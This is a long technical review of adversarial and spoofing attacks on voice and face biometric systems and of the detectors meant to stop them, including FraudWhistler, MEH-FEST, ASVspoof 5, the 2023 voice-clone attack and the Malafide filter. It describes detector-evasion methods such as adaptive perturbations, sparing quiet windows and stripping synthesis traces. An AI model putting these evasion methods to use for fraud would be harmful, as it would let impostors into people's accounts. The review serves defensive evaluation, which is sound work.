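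Suppose a genuine recording scores 0.75, and adding noise lowers its score to 0.65. An impostor's recording scores 0.10, the perturbation raises this to 0.70, and adding the same noise lowers it to 0.15. The genuine and perturbed recordings had similar scores before the noise was added, but the genuine one lost 0.10 and the perturbed one lost 0.55.

Adversarial examples do not have to behave this way. If the score were a fixed weighted sum of the sound samples, adding the same noise would change both scores by the same amount, and the test would be useless. Neural networks are more complicated than that, and a perturbation computed for one waveform often works less well on a slightly different one. How much less depends on the distortion, so Wang and colleagues compared 15 of them. For each distortion d they measured the drop in score,

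DS(x) = s(x) − s(d(x)),

and subtracted the drop for genuine recordings from the drop for adversarial examples. They then repeated this with an adaptive attacker, who had optimised the perturbation to survive that particular distortion. The scores were cosine similarities, which range from −1 to 1.

| Distortion | Extra drop, static attacker | Extra drop, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
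| Compression | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Rounding of sample values | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Reverberation | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Deleting frequency bands | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Deleting short stretches | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Smoothing (rejected) | 0.43 | −0.20 |

Noise kept most of its effect against the adaptive attacker, but under seven of the 15 distortions, including smoothing, the attacker made the perturbed recordings more stable than genuine speech. Wang and colleagues rejected those seven and two more that added at least 16 times the original processing time, leaving the six that FraudWhistler uses.

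### From one recording to fourteen numbers

The detector applies noise and rounding at two strengths each and the other four distortions at one, which makes eight distorted copies. It then works as follows:

1. The matcher scores the original recording against the enrolled voice, giving s(x).
2. The matcher scores each of the eight copies.
3. The detector subtracts the original score from each of these, giving eight differences, D_i = s(d_i(x)) − s(x). If the score has fallen, D_i is negative.
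4. For noise and for rounding, it takes the absolute gap between the differences at the two strengths. These two numbers measure how quickly the score changes as the distortion gets stronger.
5. It calculates the variance, range, mean and maximum of the eight differences.

Wang and colleagues fed the resulting 14 numbers to a one-class SVM, the kind of anomaly detector described earlier, and trained it only on genuine recordings. But the features still depended on attacks, because they chose the distortions and tuned their settings by how well the distortions exposed adversarial examples from one common algorithm.

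FraudWhistler also needs the matcher's scores. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the decisions to accept or refuse, the system handled just 31.11% of genuine recordings correctly. The distortions apparently push many genuine recordings below the threshold too, probably because the stronger noise has about 80% of the power of the speech. A bank that rents a matcher from a supplier could not add this detector unless the supplier disclosed the scores.

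### What it caught

The tests used VCTK, a collection of recordings of 110 English speakers reading newspaper sentences. Wang and colleagues chose ten speakers as target users and, for each target, ten others as impostors. They ran five attack algorithms on each pair, which gave 500 adversarial examples. One algorithm hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds in the speech, and another computes a single perturbation that works on anyone's voice. For each target they also set aside 70 genuine recordings to train the detector and 30 to test it. The matcher was ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used neural network for speaker recognition.

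| Verification results | Matcher alone | With FraudWhistler |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted | 16.6% | 97.6% |
| Genuine recordings handled correctly | 99.67% | 94.33% |

The 97.6% is the share of attacks that failed for any reason. The detector itself flagged 87.8% of the adversarial examples. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the matcher | 405 | 12 | 417 |
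| Did not fool the matcher | 34 | 49 | 83 |
| Total | 439 | 61 | 500 |

FraudWhistler caught 97% of the attacks that would have succeeded, but only 41% of those that would have failed anyway. A failed attack already has a low score, so distorting the recording can't lower it much. The errors of the matcher and detector are far from independent, and here the dependence helps the defender. If they were independent, 10.2% of attacks would get through (the 83.4% that matched multiplied by the 12.2% that escaped the detector), but only 2.4% did.

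FraudWhistler's average detection rate was 89.3% over verification and two tasks in which the system must name the speaker. The abstract reports 98.7% accuracy in detecting adversarial examples, but that figure is the average resistance of the whole system over the same three tasks.

FraudWhistler's resistance varied by at most 3.7 percentage points across the five attack algorithms. The resistance of WaveGuard, an earlier detector that also alters the audio and compares the results, varied by 36.7 points and was lowest against the hidden and universal perturbations. Combining several distortions therefore seems to help against unfamiliar attacks, as long as the attacks are static.

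The number of genuine recordings wrongly rejected rose from 1 in 300 to 17 in 300. At the earlier rate of 100 attacks per million attempts, the detector would stop 81 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and turn away about 53,000 more genuine users, or roughly 660 for each attack stopped. These figures may be optimistic, because the training and test recordings came from the same ten people reading the same kind of text, so the detector was not tested on a new user's voice.

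Wang and colleagues also trained the detector with one matcher and used it with another. A detector trained with ECAPA-TDNN kept the system's resistance above 94% on two older matchers. When the detector was trained with GE2E, the weakest of the three matchers, resistance was below 90% on all three. An operator can therefore reuse the detector with a different matcher, but should train it with a strong one.

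### The adaptive test and its listeners

An adaptive attacker has to find a perturbation r that makes the recording match the victim and keeps the match after every distortion. Wang and colleagues used the objective

minimise L(x + r) + Σ c_i L(d_i(x + r)), with no value in r larger than ε,

where L is small when the matcher takes a recording for the victim's, the sum runs over the six distortions, and the constants c_i set their weights. They used BPDA to get a gradient through the rounding step and EOT for the four distortions that involve random choices. These are the right tools, and testing a new detector in this way at all was better than common practice in the field. Of the eleven earlier attack papers on speaker recognition that Wang and colleagues list, only two considered defences.

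Attacks succeeded more often as the perturbation budget ε increased from 0.001 to 0.10, and the success rate reached about 75% as the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 15 dB. At 15 dB, the speech has about 32 times the power of the perturbation, but the perturbation is usually still loud enough to hear.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report an accuracy of 84% in the worst case. To get this figure they recruited 31 volunteers, most of them aged 18 to 25, and played each one 60 adversarial examples with budgets between 0.001 and 0.01. The volunteers had to say whether each recording was genuine or adversarial. As the budget grew, they recognised more of the attacks and the protected system resisted fewer. The two curves crossed at 84%. If R(ε) is the system's resistance and H(ε) the listeners' accuracy, the worst case is

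min over ε of max(R(ε), H(ε)) = 84%.

This counts an attack budget as covered if either the machine or the listeners do well against it. That might be reasonable for a smart speaker in a shared office, where a colleague could notice a strange hiss, but it is much less reasonable for an automated telephone line, where the attacker can play the recording alone and only a computer receives it.

A service with no human listeners shouldn't expect the 84%, because only R(ε) counts there, and it falls to about 25% when three-quarters of attacks succeed. This is not far above the 16.6% that the matcher achieved with no detector, although the attacks in that test had different settings. The detector still makes the attacker use a louder perturbation, which another check might detect.

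The listening test was also easier than detecting fakes in practice. The volunteers knew that some recordings might be fake, and every recording they heard was an adversarial example. Answering "adversarial" every time would have scored 100%, so the test doesn't measure how often people would mistake a genuine speaker with a cold or a bad line for a fake.

A stronger attack than the one Wang and colleagues used may well exist. Their objective rewards a high score on every distorted copy but leaves out the one-class classifier that makes the final decision. The classifier could still flag an attack with high scores, for example if those scores moved less than a genuine speaker's would. An attacker could add a penalty for triggering the classifier, so that the attack imitates the normal pattern of small drops. This would follow Tramèr and colleagues' advice to choose a loss that covers the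 whole defence.

The pseudocode in the appendix distorts the original recording before adding the perturbation, so the perturbation is never distorted. An attack computed this way would be weaker against the real detector. The order may be only a slip in the notation, since BPDA and EOT would have had no purpose if the attack had really been computed this way.

Wang and colleagues suggest making the distortions unpredictable so that an attacker can't prepare for them. This would probably slow down an attacker who uses EOT and make the perturbation louder, but not prevent the attack.

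### Nine runs of the matcher

FraudWhistler's reported overhead is 1.92% of the matcher's running time. The matcher takes 178.6 milliseconds per recording. FraudWhistler adds 3.160 milliseconds to create the distorted copies and 0.268 to calculate and classify the features, for a total of 3.428.

This leaves out the step that takes the most computation. The matcher has to score eight copies as well as the original, so it runs nine times instead of once. Those runs would take 1,607 milliseconds if done one after another, and the total would be about nine times the original running time. A server with a good graphics processor can score the copies together, which would shorten the wait considerably but not reduce the extra computation.

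Even the time for the distortions looks too low. In the earlier comparison of 15 distortions, the six that FraudWhistler uses together added about 40% to the running time. The extra memory that Wang and colleagues report, 2.3 kilobytes, also looks too low, because one second of speech, at 16,000 samples of two bytes each, takes 32 kilobytes.

A delay of about a second would hardly matter at a bank that receives a few logins a minute, but a ninefold increase in the matcher's computation could be a serious obstacle for a large call centre or a cheap smart speaker.

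### Looking for the perturbation itself

A detector that examines only the sound avoids this drawback. The obvious approach is to train a neural network on labelled examples, as most face PAD systems do. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, built such a detector and tested it on speakers it had not trained on. It was over 99% accurate when the attack was the same in training and testing.

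The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When the attacker had computed the perturbations on a different matcher, the worst EER was 6.27%, although the threshold sometimes had to be adjusted. Changing the perturbation method raised the EER much more. A detector trained on a method that alters the whole input had an EER of 50.55% on one that alters a single value at a time, which is no better than guessing. When the training and test methods were swapped, the EER was 10.15%. Training on both methods brought the EER below 1% on each, but that does not help with a third method.

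The size of the perturbations used in training also affected accuracy. A detector trained on small perturbations recognised larger ones almost perfectly, while one trained on larger perturbations was only 48.65% accurate on small ones. Developers should therefore train on the smallest perturbations that still fool the matcher. Li and colleagues added their perturbations directly to the acoustic features that the matcher uses, without turning them back into sound, so they had more freedom than a real attacker would.

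Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, found a much simpler clue. People pause while speaking, and the pauses contain very little high-frequency sound. A perturbation often resembles white noise spread over the whole recording, so it fills the pauses as well. Chen's detector, MEH-FEST, cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 32 milliseconds, measures the energy between 7 and 8 kHz in each, and keeps the smallest value:

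E = min over m of Σ |S[k, m]|².

S[k, m] is the strength of frequency k in window m, and the sum runs over the frequencies in that band. In one example recording, the perturbation raised E from 0.0000077 to 0.0019, a factor of about 250. The threshold is the average E of genuine recordings plus three standard deviations, so it can be set without examples of attacks.

MEH-FEST detected FAKEBOB, an attack that uses only the matcher's scores, almost perfectly. It flagged none of 120 genuine recordings. It missed one of 1,872 attacks on one type of matcher, and that attack had failed to fool the matcher. The calculation took 3.37 milliseconds and did not involve the matcher.

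Chen then tried two adaptive attacks. The simpler one used a smaller perturbation budget. At an eighth of the usual budget, MEH-FEST missed 93.16% of the attacks, but only 42.06% of them fooled the matcher, down from 90.24% at the usual budget. Adding a little noise to each recording before matching cut the matcher's error rate on these attacks to 7.35% and barely affected genuine users. However, Chen computed the perturbations without the added noise, so this last result applies to a static attacker.

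The other attack left the quietest window of the recording unperturbed. It evaded MEH-FEST completely and fooled the matcher as often as before. Chen responded by measuring the second-quietest window, but the attacker could then spare two windows, and so on. The detector still worked when the attacker spared ten windows and Chen measured the eleventh. When the attacker spared 30, the detector missed every attack, and 85.37% of the attacks fooled the matcher. Resetting the threshold by hand reduced the misses to 17.52% but flagged 15.83% of genuine recordings. Even these results favour the defender, because the tests always gave the detector the number of spared windows.

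MEH-FEST and FraudWhistler have opposite weaknesses. MEH-FEST can miss a quiet perturbation, but distortion easily disturbs it. A loud perturbation can survive distortion but adds more energy to the pauses. Running both detectors would make evasion harder, but an attacker could still evade them with a loud perturbation that leaves the pauses unchanged.

### Small perturbations of faces

Researchers have built similar detectors for face matchers. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) measures how far an image's features are from the typical features of each of 500 people at each of 16 stages in the matcher's network, which gives 8,000 distances. A second network learns to use these distances to tell genuine images from adversarial examples. The idea is that an altered picture of an impostor may start close to the impostor's own pictures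 and move towards the victim's only in the later stages.

This detector was trained on attacks that make a classifier choose the wrong name. It reportedly generalised to attacks that imitate the victim's feature vector, which are more dangerous to a matcher. The imitation attack used in the test matched the victim's features at only one stage of the network. An adaptive attacker could try to match them at several stages to produce a more normal path through the network.

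A public competition has since tested newer face detectors on a much larger scale. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, gave entrants images perturbed by ten methods and evaluated the detectors on a hidden set of 264,000 attacks by four methods, three of them new to the entrants. The main results were:

| Entry | Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine images flagged (BPCER) |
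|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first version | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second version | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |

BioLab's winning network learned to recognise each of the ten adversarial methods in its training data separately, then added up the ten scores to decide whether an image was adversarial. It did much better on unfamiliar methods than Li and colleagues' detector, probably in part because it was trained on ten methods rather than one. The two BioLab versions used the same design with different training lengths and thresholds. The second flagged almost five times as many genuine images as the first but detected only negligibly more adversarial ones.

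All the detectors did worst on a grid of black lines drawn over the face. The grid is plainly visible, and the organisers used it only to stop the matcher from recognising somebody, so it would not help an impostor. The impersonation attacks all used gradient-based perturbations, which the best detectors caught almost every time. Without a detector, even the most robust matcher in the competition's other track accepted 19.84% of one type of impersonation and 6.10% of the other.

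These are excellent results against a static attacker. Tremoço and colleagues computed the gradient-based perturbations on a public ArcFace model before any of the detectors existed. BioLab's APCER of 0.19% is therefore not evidence of how its detector would perform against an attacker who has a copy of its network. The same was true of the original results for the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke.

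### Loudspeakers and unfamiliar recordings

A perturbation that an attacker plays aloud has to survive the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. Wang and colleagues tested FraudWhistler by playing their adversarial examples to smartphones across a table. The protected system resisted at least 96% of them at every distance and with every phone. Some of this resistance came from the room, since the matcher alone resisted at least 95% with background noise at 60 dB. Wang and colleagues played only adversarial examples, so the experiment does not show how many genuine speakers the detector would have flagged in the same room.

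FraudWhistler was tested on perturbations that were not designed for playback. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) designed perturbations for playback by training a network to imitate the effects of particular loudspeakers and phones, and including it in the attack. Against one matcher, this raised the success rate after playback from 33.5% to 66.9%. It made no difference against ECAPA-TDNN, the type of matcher that FraudWhistler guarded, because ordinary perturbations already succeeded 100% of the time. The phone was only 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio, conditions that strongly favour an attacker.

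The resulting collection contains about 630,000 adversarial recordings. Wang, Lei and colleagues used most of it to compare their own one-class detector, CODA-OCC, with one that works much like FraudWhistler. The second detector resynthesises each recording to remove any perturbation and checks how much the matcher's score changes. Its equal error rate was 19.8%, compared with 11.2% for CODA-OCC.

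At its chosen threshold, the score-change detector missed 30% of the attacks, partly because it used one matcher while the attackers had aimed many of the perturbations at others. A perturbation that does not fool this matcher does not raise its score, so removing the perturbation changes the score little. As in FraudWhistler's results, some of these misses are harmless, because the matcher would have refused the recording anyway. The comparison counts them all as errors, so it understates how well such a detector protects its own matcher.

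The false alarms are a more serious weakness, especially on recordings from online videos. The score-change detector flagged 5.2% of genuine audiobook recordings, close to FraudWhistler's rate on VCTK, but 17.3% of genuine video recordings, which are noisier and sometimes include a second voice. CODA-OCC flagged 2.6% of the audiobook recordings and 19.9% of the video recordings, even though its training included genuine speech from both sources. An ordinary one-class detector trained only on audiobooks flagged 65.7% of the video recordings.

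## Voice-spoofing countermeasures and the 2023 attack on them

FraudWhistler protects a matcher from small perturbations added to an impostor's own voice. An attacker with a good clone of the victim's voice doesn't need these perturbations, so many voice authentication systems also use a countermeasure, which checks for signs of replayed or synthetic speech. The best entry in a 2024 competition had an equal error rate of 2.59%, but countermeasures rely partly on incidental features of synthetic speech. In 2023, two researchers showed that altering those features let roughly 4 to 35 times as many fakes through.

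### Traces of replay and synthesis

When an attacker plays a recording of the victim, the sound passes through a loudspeaker and often a second room before it reaches the microphone. Loudspeakers distort loud and quiet sounds differently, and a countermeasure can learn to detect this distortion. A simpler protection is to ask the caller to repeat a random phrase, which no existing recording is likely to contain. The attacker then has to create the phrase, either with text-to-speech software trained on the victim's voice or with voice conversion, which makes a recording of someone else sound like the victim.

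*Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) describes several of the traces that distinguish synthetic speech from live recordings. In a live recording, the pauses contain breathing, microphone noise and the fading echo of the last word. Synthesis software often makes pauses too quiet or too long, leaves out the echo of a real room, and adds faint noise at particular frequencies. None of these traces is part of the victim's voice, so an attacker may be able to remove them and still match that voice.

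Developers train most countermeasures on labelled examples, as they do for face PAD. Older networks take a chart of the energy at each frequency over time, while many newer ones take the sound wave itself. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) uses a network called AASIST as a reference. AASIST takes four seconds of sound as 64,000 numbers, extracts patterns across time and frequency, relates them to one another, and outputs a single score. The most accurate countermeasures now start from a network such as wav2vec 2.0, which has already learned general features of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. Developers then fine-tune that network on labelled fakes.

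A system that prompts for a phrase t accepts a recording x only if

s(x) > τ, d(x) ≥ τ_d, and a speech recogniser transcribes x as t.

Other systems fuse the scores of the matcher and the countermeasure, or train one network to do both jobs.

### ASVspoof 5

Most research on countermeasures uses data from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions named after automatic speaker verification (voice matching). *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) traces how the fakes changed, from early statistical synthesis in 2015 to more realistic replays in 2019 and neural voice clones in 2021. By then the 2019 dataset had become easy for strong detectors such as AASIST, which had an EER of only 0.83% on the synthetic speech in that set.

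The fifth edition, in 2024, was much harder. Earlier editions took their genuine speech from about 100 people recorded in an echo-free chamber, while ASVspoof 5 drew on a collection of speech from more than 4,000 people recorded on many kinds of device. Its main test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, made by 16 methods that did not appear in the training data. The organisers compressed many of the recordings, some to telephone quality, and cut the silence before and after the speech. They did not include replayed recordings.

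They ranked entries by a detection cost that reflects how rare and how harmful attacks are. They assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that missing a fake does ten times as much harm as flagging a genuine recording. After rescaling, this gives

cost = 1.9 × BPCER + APCER,

so a countermeasure that passes everything has a cost of 1. The table gives the lowest cost each one could reach at any threshold.

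| Countermeasure | EER | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (reference) | 36.04% | 0.83 |
| AASIST (reference) | 29.12% | 0.71 |
| Best entry, competition data only | 8.61% | 0.24 |
| Best entry, outside data allowed | 2.59% | 0.075 |

The organisers had trained AASIST on the new data, so using an old detector on unfamiliar recordings does not alone explain its EER of 29.12%. The design had nearly solved the 2019 test but performed poorly on varied recordings and better fakes. Most of the strong entries in the last category used networks like wav2vec 2.0, which were pre-trained on a much wider range of speech.

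An EER of 2.59% would still be a problem for a bank. At the earlier rate of 100 attacks per million attempts, the winning countermeasure would raise about 266 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Its threshold also needs adjusting. The organisers calculated a second cost at a preset threshold of about −0.64, which is correct if scores measure the strength of evidence on a standard logarithmic scale. But the winner's scores ran from 0 to 1, so every recording passed, including every fake, and its cost was 1. Rescaling the scores can fix this without changing how well they separate fakes from genuine speech. The third-placed entry was much closer to being ready for use, with an EER of 3.42% and a cost of 0.14 at the preset threshold.

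A second track tested the countermeasure and matcher together, using a detection cost that also counted errors on ordinary impostors. The organisers' matcher had an EER of about 5% on ordinary impostors but did much worse on clones. Its cost was 0.69 with no working countermeasure, and adding AASIST reduced this only to 0.68. The best entries reached 0.28 with the competition's data and 0.076 with outside data. All the top entries combined a separate matcher and countermeasure.

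ASVspoof 5 was the first edition to include adversarial attacks. Contributors could test their voice clones against a stand-in matcher and stand-in countermeasures and use the results to tune their software. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test also used the Malafide filter, which hides traces of spoofing from a countermeasure, the Malacopula filter, which strengthens the voice match, or both. The published summary pools the results for all 16 attacks, so it does not show how much the filters raised the entrants' errors. Contributors tuned their fakes without access to the entrants' countermeasures, so even the winning countermeasure was not tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

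### Removing the traces

Kassis and Hengartner assumed a black-box attacker, who sees only whether the system accepts or refuses. The attacker has a few attempts and must answer a random prompt within seconds, but has enough recordings of the victim to train voice-cloning software.

The adversarial attacks in earlier sections use a model's gradients or scores, or a stand-in model. Kassis and Hengartner argued that different countermeasures rely on much the same traces of spoofing, so an attacker who removes those traces needs no model of the countermeasure. They altered cloned speech so that its pauses, echoes, background noise and balance of frequencies were closer to those of a live recording. They also used a stand-in matcher to make the voice match the victim's more closely. The process took about four seconds.

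The researchers tested the attack on 14 published countermeasures, since the commercial ones were not publicly available. Their 474 clones imitated 48 people and came from 13 synthesis methods. They picked these clones by ear from several thousand for their quality, so the results apply to a capable attacker's clones, not average ones. The table shows five of the countermeasures, including those with the best and worst results. Except for the first column, the figures are the share of clones each countermeasure passed as genuine.

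| Countermeasure | EER on ASVspoof | Unaltered clones | Altered clones | Altered clones, by phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 0.82% | 1.89% | 11.60% | 6.03% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.06% | 3.16% | 12.03% | 22.15% |
| LCNN | 5.06% | 3.16% | 17.93% | Not tested |
| AASIST | 0.83% | 2.32% | 24.89% | 26.54% |
| MCG | 1.78% | 1.90% | 65.82% | 32.46% |

A low EER did not predict resistance to the attack. AASIST had an EER less than a fifth of LCNN's, yet accepted more of the altered clones. EERs on ordinary fakes measure how well a countermeasure uses whatever traces are present, including traces an attacker can easily remove.

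Some countermeasures depended heavily on audio outside the speech. Replacing only the silence at the start and end of each voice clone raised the share that passed one countermeasure, AIR, from 2.32% to 15.61%. ASVspoof 5 removed that clue by cutting these silences from its test.

Phone calls discard high frequencies and compress the sound, and only eight of the 14 countermeasures worked well enough on such audio to be included in the phone test. The wav2vec countermeasure, whose developers had added noise to its training data, resisted the attack better by phone than over the internet. Kassis and Hengartner suggest simulating a phone line inside the system, because the fine detail a phone line removes also seems to help the attacker.

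Two direct repairs also failed. With the pauses cut out of every recording, a countermeasure designed for speech without pauses had an equal error rate of 24.34% even before any attack. Another version, which ignored frequencies above 4 kHz, accepted only 0.63% of unaltered clones but 11.18% of altered ones.

The alterations made the clones less convincing to people. Kassis and Hengartner asked 20 volunteers whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. The volunteers answered "different" for 18% of pairs in which both recordings were genuine and from one person, 30% of pairs with an unaltered clone, and 50% of pairs with an altered one. Kassis and Hengartner describe the last figure as no better than a random guess. But the volunteers could also answer "not sure", and they called the altered clones different nearly three times as often as genuine pairs. A bank employee who reviewed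 a suspicious call might therefore notice that the voice sounded wrong.

### From one attempt to six

An altered clone also has to match the victim and contain the right words. The five matchers in the study accepted between 65.3% and 100% of the altered clones. The lowest rate was for Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial matcher for call centres, which had no countermeasure at the time. Two commercial speech recognisers correctly transcribed an average of 86% of a small sample.

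The University of Waterloo's statement *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* gives the best-known results. A single four-second attack on Amazon Connect succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate rose to over 40% in less than thirty seconds. Against weaker systems, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts.

The statement does not name the countermeasure in the Amazon test. In the paper, Kassis and Hengartner calculated combined results by pairing Voice ID with each of the academic countermeasures. Amazon added its own countermeasure after they reported their findings, but they did not test it in the paper.

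The difference between 10% and 40% need not mean that the attack improved over those thirty seconds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 10%, this gives 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% for five attempts, which would take about 20 seconds, and 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% for six. Some other values are:

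| Success per attempt | Within three attempts | Within six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 3% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 57% | 92% | 99% |

An attacker with six attempts still has about a one in six chance of getting into a system that stops 97% of attempts. The calculated chance for Voice ID with the wav2vec countermeasure was similar, at 16.49% for six attempts and 8.62% for three.

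The 99% figure also comes from this formula. Kassis and Hengartner measured the share of altered clones that passed both a countermeasure and a matcher, multiplied it by 0.86 to account for the speech recogniser, and calculated the six-attempt success rate from the result. They did not make six attempts on each account. Their highest result, 99.33%, corresponds to about 57% per attempt. The lowest six-attempt result was 9.55%, for Voice ID with LCNN, although they call a pairing with 15.55% the strongest defence.

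Real attempts on one account may not be independent. Suppose clones of half the victims succeed 20% of the time and clones of the other half never do. The average success rate is still 10%, but six attempts succeed against 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁶) ≈ 37% of victims instead of 47%. If a clone of a given person either always works or never does, extra attempts don't help. But an attacker who changes the clone after each refusal might do better than 47%. The six-attempt figures are estimates until someone tests repeated attempts directly.

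They still show why a service's operators need to know the number of attempts as well as the success rate per attempt. A limit on failed attempts keeps that number small if the attacker cannot get around it.

### When fooling one test hurts the other

The calculated results are somewhat more encouraging for defenders. Removing the factor of 0.86 and working back to a single attempt gives, for each countermeasure, the share of altered clones that passed both it and Voice ID. The table compares this share with the product of the separate pass rates for Voice ID and the countermeasure.

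| Countermeasure | Expected if independent | Share that passed both |
|---|---|---|
| MCG | 43% | 40% |
| AASIST | 16% | 13% |
| wav2vec | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| LCNN | 11.7% | 1.9% |

With LCNN, about one-sixth as many clones got through as the separate rates would suggest. The clones that lost the most traces of synthesis may also have lost some of their likeness to the victim. Another possible explanation is that some synthesis methods produce a good likeness with obvious traces, while others produce a poorer likeness with fewer traces.

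A filter that targets the countermeasure directly gives clearer evidence. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, looked for one filter m that makes all the fakes from a given synthesis method seem genuine:

maximise Σ d(m ∗ x_i) over m, where (m ∗ x)[n] = Σ m[k] · x[n − k].

Each value of the filtered sound is a weighted sum of nearby values of the original, much as an echo adds delayed copies of a sound to itself. Panariello and colleagues fixed the central weight at 1, so the original speech stayed dominant. An attacker can compute the filter in advance and apply it to any phrase. One such filter against the RawNet2 countermeasure mainly weakened a few frequency bands, probably those where the countermeasure had detected traces of the spoofing method.

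Each filter in the table targets the countermeasure it is tested on, with full access to it, and all the filters have the same length. The combined system fuses the countermeasure's score with a matcher's score.

| Countermeasure | Its EER | With Malafide | EER of combined system | With Malafide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71% | 9.73% | 1.23% | 11.21% |
| RawNet2 | 3.29% | 21.46% | 2.62% | 6.96% |
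| wav2vec | 1.01% | 6.81% | 1.46% | 1.57% |

Malafide raised the wav2vec countermeasure's EER almost sevenfold but hardly affected the combined system. Panariello and colleagues think this is probably because this more complex countermeasure takes more distortion to fool, and the distortion makes the voice match the target speaker less closely. The comparison with AASIST supports this explanation, because adding a matcher did not protect that simpler countermeasure. However, they did not measure the loss of likeness directly.

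This is the strongest argument for combining a matcher with a countermeasure. Each test limits what the attacker can do to pass the other, so together they stop attacks that would beat the countermeasure alone. But the filter was optimized only against the countermeasure's score. An adaptive attacker would add the matcher's score, as in the combined objectives described earlier, and might find a filter that gets past the countermeasure with less damage to the voice's likeness to the target speaker.

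The EERs also understate how severe the attack would be in deployment, because an operator would have set the threshold before seeing the filtered fakes.

The filters were less reliable against countermeasures they did not target. Filters targeting AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to as much as 23.93%, but wav2vec's to no more than 3.63%. Filters targeting wav2vec made fakes easier for AASIST to detect, reducing its EER from 0.71% to 0.23% or less.

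Malacopula targets the matcher instead. Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, start with a cloned recording x and a genuine recording e of the victim, and

minimise 1 − sim(f(M(x)), f(e)), where M(x) = Σ c_k ∗ xᵏ.

M raises the sound wave to several powers, passes each result through its own filter c_k, and adds the outputs. The higher powers let M create frequencies that were absent from the clone, which a Malafide filter cannot do. The attacker needs a separate M for each victim and synthesis method.

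Malacopula raised the error rates of all three matchers tested, including one not used to design the filters. But it also lowered automatic ratings of speech quality from the typical 3–4 to 1–2, and made fakes from nearly all 13 synthesis methods easier for AASIST to detect. Todisco and colleagues caution that their recordings were unusually clean. The distortion resembles background or channel noise, so the fakes might be harder to distinguish from genuine callers on a bad line.

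Altering a recording to fool the speech recogniser can also make it fail the speaker match. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) perturbed genuine recordings so that a recogniser transcribed them as chosen phrases, then checked whether each recording still matched its own speaker at a threshold that lets through 0.1% of strangers. Every recording still matched when the phrase was "open the door", but with the most damaging long sentence, one of the two matchers accepted only 44%. Long random prompts may therefore hinder an attacker who tries to change the words in a stolen recording, but not one who can synthesise the prompt directly.

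### Countermeasures and suppliers since 2024

ASVspoof 5 remains an important test of new countermeasures. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it to represent modern threats and describes it as the latest edition. But the voice-cloning software in ASVspoof 5 dates from 2024 or earlier, so a low error rate on it does not show that a countermeasure can detect voices cloned with 2026 software. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* adds that the organisers have only partly disclosed how some attacks were made, which makes results harder to reproduce.

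The dataset's compressed recordings provide some evidence about unfamiliar channels, though compressing a file differs from sending it through a real phone network. Malafide is still a useful guide to how adaptive attacks affect countermeasures based on wav2vec 2.0. With full access and the most effective filter length, it raised one such countermeasure's EER from 1.01% to 12.30%. Newer designs may do better. For example, *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) trains the matcher and countermeasure jointly on ASVspoof 5, so training can account for how they work together.

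The most visible commercial change has been Amazon's withdrawal of Voice ID, its service for authenticating callers by voice. The service gave each caller a spoofing-risk score from 0 to 100, according to *VoiceSpoofingRisk*, a page of technical documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS stopped accepting new Voice ID customers on 20 May 2025 and ended support a year later. Any bank that used the product had to find another supplier or stop matching callers by voice.

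Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes a fraud consultant, Simon Marchand, who blamed the closure on Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. This is one outsider's opinion, and it does not connect the closure with the 2023 attack. ValidSoft, a competitor, writes that Microsoft had also announced the end of Nuance Gatekeeper, another leading voice authentication product. Amazon directed its customers to Pindrop, a specialist supplier, so some probably kept voice authentication and only changed supplier. In the University of Waterloo statement, Hengartner advised companies that rely on voice alone to consider additional or stronger authentication.

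## Injected video in remote identity checks

In a remote identity check, such as one for opening a bank account online, applicants photograph a passport or driving licence and then film their own face with a phone or computer. A matcher compares the face with the photo on the document, and a detector checks that the face is live. Because applicants use their own devices, an attacker can replace the camera's output with other video, often a deepfake (a synthetic or altered video of a person). Providers try to stop this by examining the video for signs of synthesis, verifying that it came from a real camera, and asking applicants for responses that an attacker could not have prepared. Together, these defences catch some attacks that one alone would miss, but the perfect test results that vendors advertise are weak evidence of how often attackers get through.

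### Why a good face detector can miss a deepfake

"Deepfake" refers to a video's content and "injection" to how the video enters the system. A fraudster can play a deepfake on a tablet in front of the camera, which is a presentation attack, or inject an unaltered recording of the real customer.

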